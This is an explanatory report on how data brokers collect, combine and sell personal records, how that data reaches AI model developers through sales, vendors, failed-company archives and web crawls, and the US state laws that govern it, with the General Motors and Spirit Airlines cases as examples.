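# Data brokers as a source of AI training data, and the rules for tracing them

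## What data brokers are and how AI models use personal data

A data broker is a business that collects personal information about people it has no direct dealings with and sells it to others. Advertisers are the main customers, but insurers, lenders, charities, estate agents, private investigators and governments also buy data, for purposes such as fraud detection and identity checks. *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that some brokers offer more than 10,000 types of data. It also reports that 32 brokers on California's 2026 register sell to a newer kind of customer, developers of generative AI, the software that produces text, images, sound or code.

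Brokers' records can seriously harm the people in them. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026), a study of how brokers comply with Californian law, describes a group of Colorado Catholics who bought location data from mobile apps to track clergy they suspected of being gay. The purchase led to the outing of a priest in 2021.

### The missing relationship

California's *Civil Code section 1798.99.80*, reproduced on Public.law, defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects people's personal information and sells it to third parties without having a direct relationship with those people. Collecting includes buying, so a firm that buys all its records can still qualify. A for-profit firm that earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information counts as a "business" regardless of its size.

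Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining data broker* that a retailer that profiles its own shoppers is not a broker, but a firm that buys those profiles, joins them to other files and resells the result is. Acxiom, an early example, started in Arkansas in 1969 compiling mailing lists for the Democratic Party and moved into commercial direct mail in 1975. The households on such lists had usually never dealt with the company that compiled them.

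The retailer is a first party. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define a first party as a consumer-facing business that the consumer "intends and expects" to interact with. A third party is any other company that obtains the person's data, except contractors that only process it for the first party, such as a shop's card-payment processor. The agency, CalPrivacy for short, runs the state's broker registry.

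In 2024 it was revealed that General Motors (GM) had sold its customers' driving records to two data brokers without the drivers' consent. The brokers used the records to build risk scores for car insurers, and some drivers then paid higher premiums or could not get cover. GM settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, and may not sell individual customers' data for five years. GM is a first party, even though it sold the data, because it had collected the data from its own customers, who knew they were dealing with GM. The two buyers were brokers because they had no direct relationship with the drivers.

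Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, the rules for brokers in force since January 2026, a person has a direct relationship with a business only if they deliberately approached it to get its products or services, or information about them. Collecting data directly from the person is not enough. For example, a company whose tracking code runs inside another company's weather app receives data directly from the phone, but the phone's owner never chose to deal with it. Contacting a company only to ask it to delete data doesn't create a direct relationship either. A company can also be a broker for only part of the data it holds. A retailer that buys outside records about its shoppers and resells those records is a broker for them, even if the same people shop there every week.

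The definition exempts companies to the extent that federal credit-reporting or financial-privacy law covers them. It also requires a sale, so a company that gathers information about strangers without selling it is not a broker. This would exclude a model developer that copies web pages to train its own model.

Other states draw the boundary elsewhere. Brandmeyer explains in *Data Brokers & Beyond* that New Jersey's 2026 law also requires "data collectors", meaning first parties that sell their customers' data to brokers, to register. A carmaker in GM's position would therefore have to register there. Connecticut's new law does not clearly exclude data from first-party relationships, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*.

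### Personal information, inferences and sales

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which gives residents rights over their data, defines personal information broadly, as information that identifies a person or household or could reasonably be linked to one. The California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* (2024), a public guide to the law, therefore lists purchase records, browsing history, location data and fingerprints alongside names and email addresses.

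It also lists inferences, which are conclusions that a company draws from other data. For example, a broker might see nappies and infant formula in a shopping history and label the shopper a "new parent". The label may be wrong, since the shopper could be a grandparent, but once the broker adds it to a profile of that shopper, it is personal information just as the shopping history is. Brokers sell many labels of this kind, including predictions that someone will buy a product or take up a hobby.

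The definition excludes publicly available information, which includes government records and anything a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. A home address is therefore exempt if it comes from a property register but not if it comes from a loyalty-card form. This exemption matters a good deal for AI because developers draw much of their material from the open web. Data that nobody can reasonably use to identify a person is also exempt, provided the company that holds it publicly commits to keeping it that way and binds recipients to do the same.

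A trained model can count as personal information. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) added to the CCPA a list of formats in which personal information can exist, including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A model that will produce somebody's private phone number on request would seem to qualify. The bill's definitions do not specify what a company must do to such a model when that person asks for deletion.

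In Californian law, a sale of personal data is a transfer to a third party for money or anything else of value, so swapping data for software or services can be a sale. According to the Attorney General's guide, sharing means handing over data for advertising that follows people across websites and services. The CCPA counts this as sharing whether or not money changes hands. A broker that supplies records for model training in return for payment is therefore selling them, but would rarely be sharing them in the statutory sense, because the purpose is not advertising.

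### How a model learns from data, and how a product looks things up

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers use training data to set these numbers, usually in two stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer assembles a very large collection of text, mostly web pages, books and computer code, and cuts it into short pieces called tokens. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token. A program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument. It can also learn to repeat some passages almost word for word, especially ones that occur many times in the collection.

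Later training uses much smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. These typically contain questions paired with good answers, competing answers that human raters have ranked, and tasks with results that a computer can check. Another company can also fine-tune a finished model, which means continuing its training on a specialised dataset of the company's own. A few thousand customer records would be a tiny share of a pretraining dataset, but they might make up most of a fine-tuning dataset and so have a larger effect on what the model does.

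An AI product can use personal data without training a model on it. For example, a salesperson might ask a sales assistant built on a language model about a prospective client. The software searches a database, which the company may well license from a broker, and copies the client's record into the model's input along with the question. The model then writes its answer from the record. Engineers call this retrieval. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so if someone deletes the record from the database, the next answer cannot draw on it. If the model was trained on the record, there is no separate entry to delete, because whatever the model learned from it is spread across the parameters.

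The two uses can overlap. If the company that runs the sales assistant keeps its conversations and later trains on them, the client's record passes from the database into the model's parameters. Knowing that a broker sold data to an AI developer is also not enough to tell which use the buyer intended.

Stanford HAI notes that new datasets are becoming more valuable for training AI systems, but that little is known about how developers use the data they buy. One likely reason to buy from brokers is that purchase histories, movements and household characteristics are scarce on the open web. A company that wants a model to predict what customers will do, or to write advertising for particular kinds of people, needs examples that connect those characteristics with behaviour. Developers could also use broker files to check whether a dataset under-represents some region or age group. Some purchases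 may have nothing to do with models, since an AI company can buy sales leads or an identity-checking service like any other business. These motives are plausible, but nobody has yet published good evidence of how common each one is.

Developers also train models on personal data without meaning to. The web contains CVs, court judgments, obituaries, family blogs and forum arguments between people using their real names. It also contains people-search sites, which are brokers that show addresses and similar details to anyone. A program that copies the web for training can pick up those sites' pages, so a developer that has never paid a broker can still have broker data in its training collection. Some developers also train on chatbot conversations, into which users paste other people's emails and medical letters.

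### The law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Federal statutes protect specific kinds of records, such as credit reports and medical files, but do not cover most marketing data. The FTC studied nine brokers in 2014 and asked Congress for legislation, but Congress passed none. States have acted instead, and by 2027 nearly half of them will have a comprehensive consumer privacy law, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026).

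Most of these laws let a company collect and sell personal data until the person opts out. California follows this pattern for adults but requires a business to get permission before selling the data of anyone it knows to be under 16. An opt-out offers little protection against a company the person has never heard of. It also stops only future sales, so it comes too late for data a buyer has already used to train a model.

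Some states now ban certain sales of personal data regardless of whether the person has consented. Maryland banned the sale of sensitive data in 2024, and New Jersey followed in June 2026, with a penalty of $50,000 per record for brokers and the companies that supply them. Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut have banned sales of precise location data. Delaware's governor signed a law that allows companies to sell sensitive data only when "strictly necessary" for something the consumer requested, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). California's governor vetoed a ban on sales of sensitive data, calling it "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

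A few states also make brokers register. Published counts of these states disagree, mostly because some include laws that have passed but do not yet bind anyone. As of December 2026, California, Oregon, Texas and Vermont run working registries, which matches the count of four in Stanford HAI's August brief. The Future of Privacy Forum counts five because it includes Connecticut, where the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026) will bar unregistered brokers from selling starting 1 January 2027. New Jersey will be the sixth, and its first registration period should run from April to June 2027, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Update on New Jersey's New Data Broker Rule* (2026).

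Stauss and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Independence Day surprise*, call New Jersey the seventh state with a data broker law, but such a law does not always create a registry. The extra state in their count is probably Nevada, which lets residents opt out of broker sales but keeps no register. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* referred to five registries in April 2025 but names only four states, the same four that run one today.

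California has gone furthest, in several steps:

- **2018.** The CCPA gave residents the right to know what a business holds about them, to have it deleted and to stop its sale. A follow-up law in 2019 required brokers to register with the Attorney General. In 2020 voters strengthened the CCPA through Proposition 24, the ballot measure that created CalPrivacy.
- **2023.** The Delete Act moved the registry to CalPrivacy and ordered the agency to build the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one person's request to every registered broker. It also filled a hole in the CCPA, whose deletion right applies only to data that a business collected from the person. A broker's data mostly comes from elsewhere, and the Delete Act covers that data and the inferences drawn from it. Brokers have had to process DROP requests since August 2026.
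- **2024.** AB 2013 required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, with effect from January 2026. AB 1008, passed in the same session, added AI systems to the formats that personal information can take.
- **2025.** SB 361 lengthened the list of facts a broker must declare each year. One of the new items is whether it sold or shared data with a developer of generative AI.

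## How brokers collect and combine personal records

A data broker usually gathers records from many sources, works out which ones concern the same person, adds its own predictions and sells the combined record. Each step makes it harder for a later buyer, such as a model developer, to find out where a particular fact came from.

### Where the records come from

Public records are the oldest source. Electoral rolls, property registers and court filings give a broker names, addresses and some family and financial history. Much of the rest comes from companies that deal directly with people. Shops sell purchase histories from their loyalty schemes, and manufacturers sell what customers write on warranty cards.

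Mobile apps supply location data. Many app developers include a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code from another company that shows adverts or measures how people use the app. The SDK can send that company the phone's location and advertising identifier, a number the operating system assigns so that advertisers can recognise the phone. Websites contain similar code, which reports the pages a browser loads and recognises the same browser on other sites.

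Brokers also collect personal records through advertising auctions. When someone opens an app that has space for an advert, an exchange sends details to many potential bidders. These can include the app's name and the phone's identifier and rough location. Every bidder receives the details, even though only one wins, so a company can take part mainly to keep the data.

Brokers also copy, or scrape, public web pages, and they buy data from each other. The FTC's 2014 study of nine brokers found that seven supplied data to one another, as Rijo notes, so a fact can pass through several brokers before it reaches a customer.

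### Matching records to one person

These sources identify people in different ways. A property register has a name and address, a loyalty scheme usually has an email address or phone number, and an app may have only an advertising identifier. *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here's what's in them* (Kravitz and Lecher, 2026) reports that brokers can also hold identifiers for smart TVs, home internet connections and cars. To build a profile, the broker has to decide which identifiers belong to the same person.

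Companies often match email addresses by hashing them. A hash function turns an address into a string of characters, and the same address always produces the same string. Two companies can therefore compare their customers without showing each other the addresses. Hashing does not make the data anonymous, because any company that already has the address can compute the string and recognise the person.

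Take an invented woman, Denise Halvorsen, who shares a house in Sacramento with her father, Donald, and her brother. A broker obtains three records:

| Source | Identifiers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket loyalty scheme | Denise Halvorsen, home address, email address | Buys vegetarian food and cat litter |
| Weather app | Advertising identifier, hashed email address | Spends most weekdays at a hospital |
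| Warranty card for a blood-glucose meter | D. Halvorsen, home address | Probably has diabetes |

The broker hashes the email address from the loyalty scheme and gets the same string that the weather app supplied. It correctly joins the two records and can now put a name to a phone that the app's record identified only by codes. The warranty card has no email address, so the broker compares the surname, initial and home address. All three match, so it adds the card to Denise's profile. But the card is Donald's, and the profile now wrongly suggests that Denise has diabetes.

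Brokers keep their matching rules private, but a standard statistical method shows how such a mistake can look safe. Suppose the broker has 250 million people on file. Before it compares anything, the odds that the warranty card is Denise's are about 1 to 250 million. Each field that agrees then multiplies the odds by this ratio:

chance of agreement if the records concern the same person ÷ chance of agreement if they concern different people

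With invented but reasonable numbers, the three fields work out as follows:

- **Address.** Two records of one person agree 80% of the time, since people move. Only two of the other 250 million people live at Denise's address, so the ratio is about 100 million.
- **Surname.** Two records of one person agree 95% of the time, and 1 in 20,000 strangers has the name Halvorsen. The ratio is 19,000.
- **Initial.** The chances are 98% and 8%, so the ratio is about 12.

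Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 90,000 to 1 that the card is hers. But this assumes the fields are independent, and people who share an address are often relatives. If half of all housemates share a surname, the ratio for the surname falls from 19,000 to about 2. The odds then fall to roughly 9 to 1, so about one such match in ten would be wrong. Unless the broker stores those odds with the diabetes entry, a buyer has no reason to trust it less than the cat litter entry.

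### Predictions and packaging

A broker also predicts details it could not collect. It can take people whose answers it knows, such as survey respondents who stated their income, and fit a statistical model that relates those answers to their address, purchases and other details. It then applies the model to everyone else. Kravitz and Lecher report that brokers estimate earnings, savings and wealth from where people live, what they have bought and what similar consumers are worth. Brokers also guess how well people sleep, whether they smoke and what their religion is. Mistakes in matching carry over into these predictions, so the glucose meter might make Denise look older and less healthy than she is.

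Brokers usually sell advertisers segments, which are labelled groups of people, such as those in a certain income band or those who visited a shop in the past 30 days. The Markup's *From heavy purchasers of pregnancy tests to the depression prone* (2023) describes a file of 650,000 segments that the advertising marketplace Xandr had offered from 93 suppliers. The file dates from May 2021, so some of the segments may no longer be on sale.

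Other customers want records they can keep. According to its website, Acxiom's clients use its marketing products to add to their own customer files and to get lists of possible customers or donors. Some brokers have sold location data in bulk. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a $160 sale of data on one week's visits to and from a Planned Parenthood clinic, which provides reproductive health care. The buyer could pick out visitors' individual phones.

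### What people found in their Acxiom files

New state privacy laws let people see some of these profiles. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, asked volunteers to request their files from large brokers and shared the results with the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup. The volunteers had received more than 100 files by September, when The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) appeared. The article focuses on Acxiom, partly because of its size and partly because it returned detailed data.

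Tracey Reed, who works for a nonprofit in Oregon, received 58 pages. They covered her supposed income, jobs, education, shopping and charitable giving, and gave coordinates for where she lived. In the files the journalists reviewed, Acxiom made predictions in more than 3,000 categories. Some were ordinary marketing scores, such as how likely someone was, from 1 to 100, to be looking to buy a Tesla Cybertruck. Others estimated how much people drank, how likely they were to have a mammogram, whether they had enough to eat and whether they could pay medical bills.

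The files also named more than 100 companies that had bought data. They included the insurers GEICO and State Farm, the banks Citi, JPMorgan Chase and US Bank, the drug company Janssen, and General Motors. Oregon and Minnesota require companies to name their buyers, while California's CCPA requires only the categories of buyer.

Much of the information was wrong. Reed said this about her own file, and Kravitz and Lecher found one report with six different guesses at the same person's age. Consumer Watchdog's earlier *Checking Out What Big Data Knows About You* found that Acxiom had 21 of 32 interests right but was wrong about the writer's education, marriage, children, occupation and income. Two colleagues' files were more accurate. These cases don't give an error rate for the industry because the people who requested files were volunteers, not a random sample. Data that is wrong about many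 individuals can still be useful to an advertiser, because a segment only has to find buyers more often than chance would. But a lender or insurer that uses the same data to judge one person needs it to be right about that person.

### The industry's case for the trade

Brokers argue that their data makes markets work better. In a 2012 reply to a congressional inquiry, Acxiom wrote that "information services fuel the global economy and infrastructure". The ACLU's *Data Brokers Release Information About Their Operations In Response to Congressional Inquiry* dismissed this claim as propaganda. Targeted advertising does help some small shops and charities, which can reach likely customers or donors without paying to reach everyone.

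Fraud detection is a better argument for data brokers. Mozilla's *What is a data broker?* explains that a company can check whether an email address is linked to past fraudulent purchases. A bank can compare a new customer's name, address and date of birth with a broker's file before it opens an account. The Democratic members of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (Joint Economic Committee Minority, 2026) also list screening tenants and job applicants among the traditional uses of brokers. Some of these services would work badly if everyone could remove their records, since fraudsters would have the most reason to do so. Some researchers also used brokers' location data to study how people moved around during the Covid-19 pandemic.

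These arguments justify collecting some kinds of data much better than others. A fraud check needs names, addresses and past transactions, but not an estimate of how much someone drinks. Researchers who study crowds seldom need to know who is in them. The same records can also help criminals, and Gueorguieva and colleagues cite cases of identity theft that relied on broker data.

### General Motors, from the car to the premium

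Insurers have reason to buy driving data because people who speed and brake hard probably have more accidents. An insurer that knows how each customer drives can charge careful drivers less and others more. The GM case is the best-documented example of a supply chain for such data.

The chain began with OnStar, GM's navigation and emergency help service. GM installed it in most new cars made after 2015, according to the complaint summarised in Insurance Journal (2025). Dealers and GM encouraged buyers to enrol in OnStar and a feature called Smart Driver, often saying it would help them assess their driving. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that enrolment was misleading and that some customers did not know they had joined Smart Driver. GM recorded hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, and collected some drivers' locations every three seconds.

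Two brokers bought the data, first Verisk and later LexisNexis Risk Solutions. The LexisNexis contract added time stamps and seat-belt use, according to The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info*. The brokers matched driving events to a person using the car's vehicle identification number in place of an email address, and their reports typically covered six months.

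Temeika Clay's insurance premium rose by 80% after GM shared 603 of her driving events (Volvoikar, 2026). Many drivers learned of the tracking only when their insurer cancelled their policy or raised its price. One told GM's customer service, "I pay you, now you’re making me pay more to my insurance company."

The *New York Times* reported GM's sales of driver data in 2024, and GM ended Smart Driver less than two months later, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced its case in January 2025 and made the settlement final a year later. GM neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans GM for five years from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies, the legal category for companies that compile reports used in credit and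 insurance decisions. For 20 years, GM must also get clear consent before it collects, uses or discloses such data, with listed exceptions.

One exception covers research and product development, as long as GM removes identifying details before it passes the data to others. The exception appears broad enough to let GM train its own models on driving data without asking the drivers. GM must also ask the companies that received its data to delete it. It may not sell to any of them again until that company confirms it received the request, but GM does not have to wait for proof of deletion. The order binds only GM, so it does not require either broker to delete anything.

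California reached its own settlement with GM in May 2026. The California Attorney General's *Consumers Must Be in the Driver's Seat* (2026) puts GM's revenue from the two brokers at about $20 million nationwide and the civil penalty at $12.75 million, the largest under the CCPA at that point. The state alleged that GM sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians between 2020 and 2024, while its privacy policy said it did not sell driving or location data. It also alleged that GM kept the data long after OnStar needed it. The settlement, which needed court approval, bans GM from selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires it to delete most of the data it holds. California drivers did not know about the sales, but their premiums did not rise, probably because state law does not let insurers use driving data to set rates.

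Drivers are also suing GM. In April 2026 a federal judge in Georgia narrowed a suit brought on behalf of a proposed class of 16 million drivers but let most of its wiretapping claims continue, Law360 reported.

GM also appears among the buyers in the Acxiom files, and it is registered as a data broker in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026).

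### Why consent seldom reaches the last buyer

GM's customers had not given meaningful consent, but even if they had, the record of it would probably have been lost when their data was sold. When someone agrees to an app's terms, the developer may log the time and the version of the terms, but the file it sells usually contains only what the buyer asked for, such as identifiers, places and dates. The conditions of use are in a contract between the developer and the buyer, and the person in the file is not a party to it. Acxiom, for example, says its contracts with clients govern how those clients use personal information.

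Combining records makes it harder to respect the terms under which each was collected. Denise's profile includes records covered by a supermarket's terms, a weather app's terms and those on a warranty card that someone else filled in. To respect all of them, the broker would have to store the source and conditions of each entry. Predictions are even harder to handle, because Denise never gave anyone an estimate of her income, and the broker's estimate may depend on dozens of entries with different conditions.

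Advertising formats leave little room for such details. Rijo explains that in OpenRTB, the common standard for advertising auctions, a segment has an identifier, a name and a value, along with the name of the company that provided it. None of these fields shows where the company got the underlying facts. The auction can also carry a signal about the person's privacy choices, but that signal concerns the current advert, not the segment's history.

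Withdrawing consent is similarly difficult. A person can tell a weather app to stop selling their location, but the app's developer may not know who bought the data from its own buyers. Some of those companies may not count as brokers under state law, as Sherman points out in *Data Brokers and Sensitive Data on US Individuals* (2021). It would help if companies agreed to record each entry's source and terms and pass those records on with the data. Without them, an AI developer that buys a finished file usually has to rely on the seller's assurance that everyone earlier in the chain had the right to pass the data on.

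## The routes by which broker data reaches model developers

Brokers' records, or personal data much like them, can reach a model developer by six routes, and the strength of the evidence varies widely from route to route. In the table below, "documented" means that the seller and the developer, or the dataset and its contents, are public knowledge. "Admitted in general terms" means that companies acknowledge the practice without naming their partners. "Plausible" means that the route would work but nobody has shown a case of it.

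| Route | Grade |
|---|---|
| Sale or licence by a broker | Admitted in general terms |
| Training-data marketplaces and vendors | Admitted in general terms |
| Archives of failed companies, and apps that pay for recordings | Documented for archives, admitted in general terms for recordings |
| Web crawls | Documented for copied voter lists, plausible for commercial people-search sites |
| Companies' own scoring models | Admitted in general terms |
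| Lookups while a model answers | Documented, but not training |

### Sales and licences by brokers

Of the 32 brokers that reported selling to developers of generative AI, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, named nine in *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026). EPIC was studying brokers that also reported sales to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, so its list leaves out any broker that sold only to AI developers. The nine sell quite different things:

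- Brandwatch, Meltwater and Socialgist collect social-media posts, forum threads or news.
- Clay and Warmly help sales teams find and identify business contacts.
- Moody's and PitchBook sell information about companies and the people who run or finance them.
- MaxMind estimates where an internet address is, and Similarweb estimates how many people visit a website.

Forum threads are the kind of text that developers already copy from the web for pretraining, and a licence gives them a cleaner copy and permission to use it. A table of internet addresses would teach a language model very little, but a developer might use it to detect fraud or work out which country a user is in. Brokers do not have to report why the buyer wanted the data, so a registry entry does not prove that the data was used for training. Some entries are also wrong. After EPIC published its list, Clay and Warmly told the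 group that they had not sold to the foreign countries, which makes their entries about AI developers less reliable too.

Developers also acknowledge buying data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists "Third Party Datasets that we purchase" among the sources in its notice on model training, and gives non-public datasets from businesses as one example. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), since replaced, referred to commercial agreements with other businesses. OpenAI has also listed information from partnerships with third parties among its sources. None of these documents names a supplier.

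Anthropic adds that it is not looking for information about particular people, although some of the material incidentally includes names, contact details and work history, and that it does not use this information to build profiles. A set of scanned books or a broker's archive of forum posts would fit this description. A file of household profiles would fit it less well, because it contains little except information about particular people.

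The notice also lists "any limits agreed with the organizations we obtain data from" among the factors that decide how long Anthropic keeps personal data, so some suppliers presumably set limits. Without such a limit, Anthropic may use the same material at several stages of training and again for later models. A broker that wanted its records kept out of future models would have to put that in the contract.

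A broker may have an invoice for the data, but only the developer's internal records could show whether a particular file was used for training, used for a fraud check or not used.

### Marketplaces and vendors

Many developers buy from specialist training-data vendors. Some vendors hire people to write and rate answers, and others obtain existing records from businesses and prepare them for training. The trade in existing records has grown quickly because developers want to build agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using ordinary software. A company's chats and emails show the steps people took to complete their work, which web pages mostly leave out.

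*报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), gives an example of how a company's records can document a fault and its solution. A support ticket records that an employee cannot log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause on the workplace chat service Slack, and one of them emails the solution. The company's code repository holds the change that fixed the fault.

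A vendor can turn these records into a training exercise by rebuilding the faulty system in a simulated workplace, which engineers call a reinforcement-learning gym, and giving the model the ticket. The model tries to fix the fault, and a program checks whether the employee can now log in. Training then makes the actions that led to success more likely. The vendor Surge AI buys archives to build such gyms, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nick Heiner, who leads that work at Surge, said varied and detailed conversations can matter more than the number of sources, so a good Slack archive can be more valuable than a different company's chats, emails and calendars combined.

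The training method affects what a model is likely to remember. In pretraining, the model learns to predict every word of an archive, so it may learn to repeat a name or phone number. In a reinforcement learning gym, the model mostly reads the archive, and training reinforces what it does with the material. It is therefore less likely to memorise personal details, although it could still learn ones that it has to type out repeatedly to complete its tasks. But a developer that buys the archive itself can also use it for pretraining.

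Prices are high enough to attract sellers. Protege, a company that helps businesses prepare and sell data, handled at least $100 million of transactions in 2026, up from $30 million the year before, according to fnnews (2026). Popular items include millions of hours of software demonstration videos and emails in which software developers solve problems. Brokers are also approaching companies that are still in business. Another item in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes pitches, reviewed by WIRED, that offered one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for documents, emails, chats and support tickets. The brokers put AI developers' spending on private data at more than $45 billion, but they were trying to persuade companies to sell. MIT Technology Review noted that no company has published tests comparing real workplace data with the alternatives, so nobody outside the industry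 knows how much it improves a model.

Some companies refuse to sell their own staff's records. In the summer of 2026, the vendor Mercor offered Warmly up to $300,000 for its internal chats, code, files and meeting transcripts, eight days after Warmly announced that the software company HubSpot would buy it. Warmly, which EPIC lists as a seller to AI developers, turned down this and several similar offers.

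One-time fees also make it harder to withdraw data later. Reddit licenses its users' posts for about $60 million a year, according to *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). A seller with a yearly contract can refuse to renew it, or insist that the buyer remove posts users have since deleted. A company that sells its archive once has much less influence over the buyer, especially if the company then shuts down.

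Whether these vendors are data brokers under Californian law probably depends on when they remove identifying details. A vendor that buys chats full of employees' names and resells them has no direct relationship with those employees, so it seems to qualify. A vendor that removes the names first can argue that it sells no personal information. Almost all the data companies claim that no identifying details reach the models, according to a WIRED passage quoted in EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, EPIC's general counsel, doubts that anonymising the data fully solves the problem. The doubt is reasonable, because colleagues could recognise the only night-shift mechanic at a small airport from a message that leaves out the name.

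Most of these deals are private, as fnnews notes, so outsiders seldom learn which developer bought what. A developer that buys a finished gym may itself never learn which company's records the vendor used.

### Archives of failed companies and paid recordings

A failed company's archive may be one of its few remaining assets to sell. The best-documented case is Spirit Airlines, a low-cost American carrier that shut down in May 2026. In August Google won an auction for its emails, chats, spreadsheets and other data with an offer of $10 million. Mercor had bid $7.5 million. Law360's *Google To Pay $10M For Spirit Airlines Data To Help AI Models* reports that, according to a notice to the bankruptcy court, Google would use anonymised data to improve its language models and other products.

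The archive includes about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and 176,000 employee records. Spirit had about 17,000 staff when it closed, so the records probably cover many former employees. Even if the entire price were for the messages, Google would have paid less than two cents for each.

The flight attendants' union objected to the sale, and 121 members of Congress criticised it. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November after Google accepted stricter terms, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale eight days later, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*. The terms are unusually detailed:

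- The sale excludes health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents.
- The rest must go through a de-identification process, and an independent assessor, chosen in collaboration with the union, must review the result.
- Google may not try to re-identify anyone.

Arjun Bhatnagar, chief executive of the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that someone always finds a way to connect the data points when such a dataset is copied, licensed or breached. Cloaked sells privacy services, but his point is fair, since Google's promise would not bind someone who stole the data. The independent review should reduce the risk because it happens before the data is used.

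Accounts differ on whether Google also gets passengers' data. 虎嗅网 reported in August that the sale excluded passenger files and frequent-flyer records. *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) reported in November that the sale included booking and frequent-flyer information. The deal may have changed between the two reports, or one of them may be wrong.

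Spirit had a direct relationship with its staff as their employer, so it was not acting as a data broker when it sold their messages, and a broker registry would not reveal the sale. The details are public because a bankruptcy court had to approve the sale. Most failing startups close without going to court, and then the public depends on what the founder or the intermediary chooses to disclose.

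One such intermediary is SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down and sells their data through a service called Asset Hub. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reported an earlier total of nearly 100 deals worth just over $1 million, or roughly $10,000 each. By October 2026 the service had handled more than 150 deals, according to Newsroom America. Keelan Miskell, the founder of a crypto startup, received about $25,000 for its code and expected some $15,000 more for its records in Google, Notion, Figma and Slack. The captioning company cielo24 sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and project tickets, according to a Forbes article quoted in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. The people who wrote those messages had no obvious reason to expect that they would be used to train a model.

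Customer records would be closer than staff emails to what brokers usually sell. SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its Grok models, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin adds that in Europe a failed company cannot sell data it never had the right to sell. American companies commonly reserve the option in their privacy policies to transfer customers' data in a merger or bankruptcy, and Anthropic's privacy notice includes such a clause.

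Some apps pay people for new recordings instead. Neon, an app that became popular in the United States in September 2025, paid users by the minute to record their phone calls, and its terms allowed it to sell the recordings to AI companies. It went offline within days, after the news site TechCrunch found that a security flaw exposed users' recordings and transcripts. Unlike most people in a broker's file, Neon's users had agreed to the sale, but the people they called had not. Neon said that it recorded only its users' side of a call, though one side can still reveal a lot about the other person.

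### Web crawls

A developer can also collect brokers' data without buying it. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, copies more than two billion web pages about once a month and gives the copies away. By Common Crawl's own count, 64% of large language models were trained on its data.

People-search sites publish many pages that a crawler could copy. In 2025, Optery, a paid service that removes people from such sites, counted the pages Google listed for each broker. It found about 3.3 million for ZoomInfo, 2.4 million for Whitepages and 1.7 million for Spokeo. Google's result counts are rough, and a site can allow Google's crawler while blocking Common Crawl's. The figures show that many of these pages are open to visitors, but not that any model has trained on them.

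There is better evidence that copied voter lists have reached model developers. Google made a text dataset called C4 from one of Common Crawl's archives and used it to train its T5 language models. Two of the 100 largest sources in C4, coloradovoters.info (40th) and flvoters.com (73rd), hosted copies of state voter registration databases. Meta also used C4 to train its first LLaMA model. Voter files are government records, so the CCPA's exemption for publicly available information probably covers them.

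Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, measured how much personal data gets through the filters on CommonPool, a scraped dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. The data comes from Common Crawl archives dating from 2014 to 2022. CommonPool's makers published a table of links and captions, not the images, along with a program that downloads each image from its original site. By default the program blurs faces that the makers' software had detected.

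In April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million entries. They used software to read text in the images and flag possible names, card numbers and other personal details. Many flags were false alarms, so they inspected flagged images by hand and counted only those they could confirm. They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports and birth certificates. They also found 142 entries that linked a full name to the person's race, religion or sexual orientation.

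The researchers counted résumés in three steps:

1. A keyword search found 3,770 possible résumés and cover letters, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded.
2. They discarded the illegible and obviously fake ones, which left 805.
3. They searched for a LinkedIn profile or news article that matched each document on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. This confirmed 168 résumés and cover letters.

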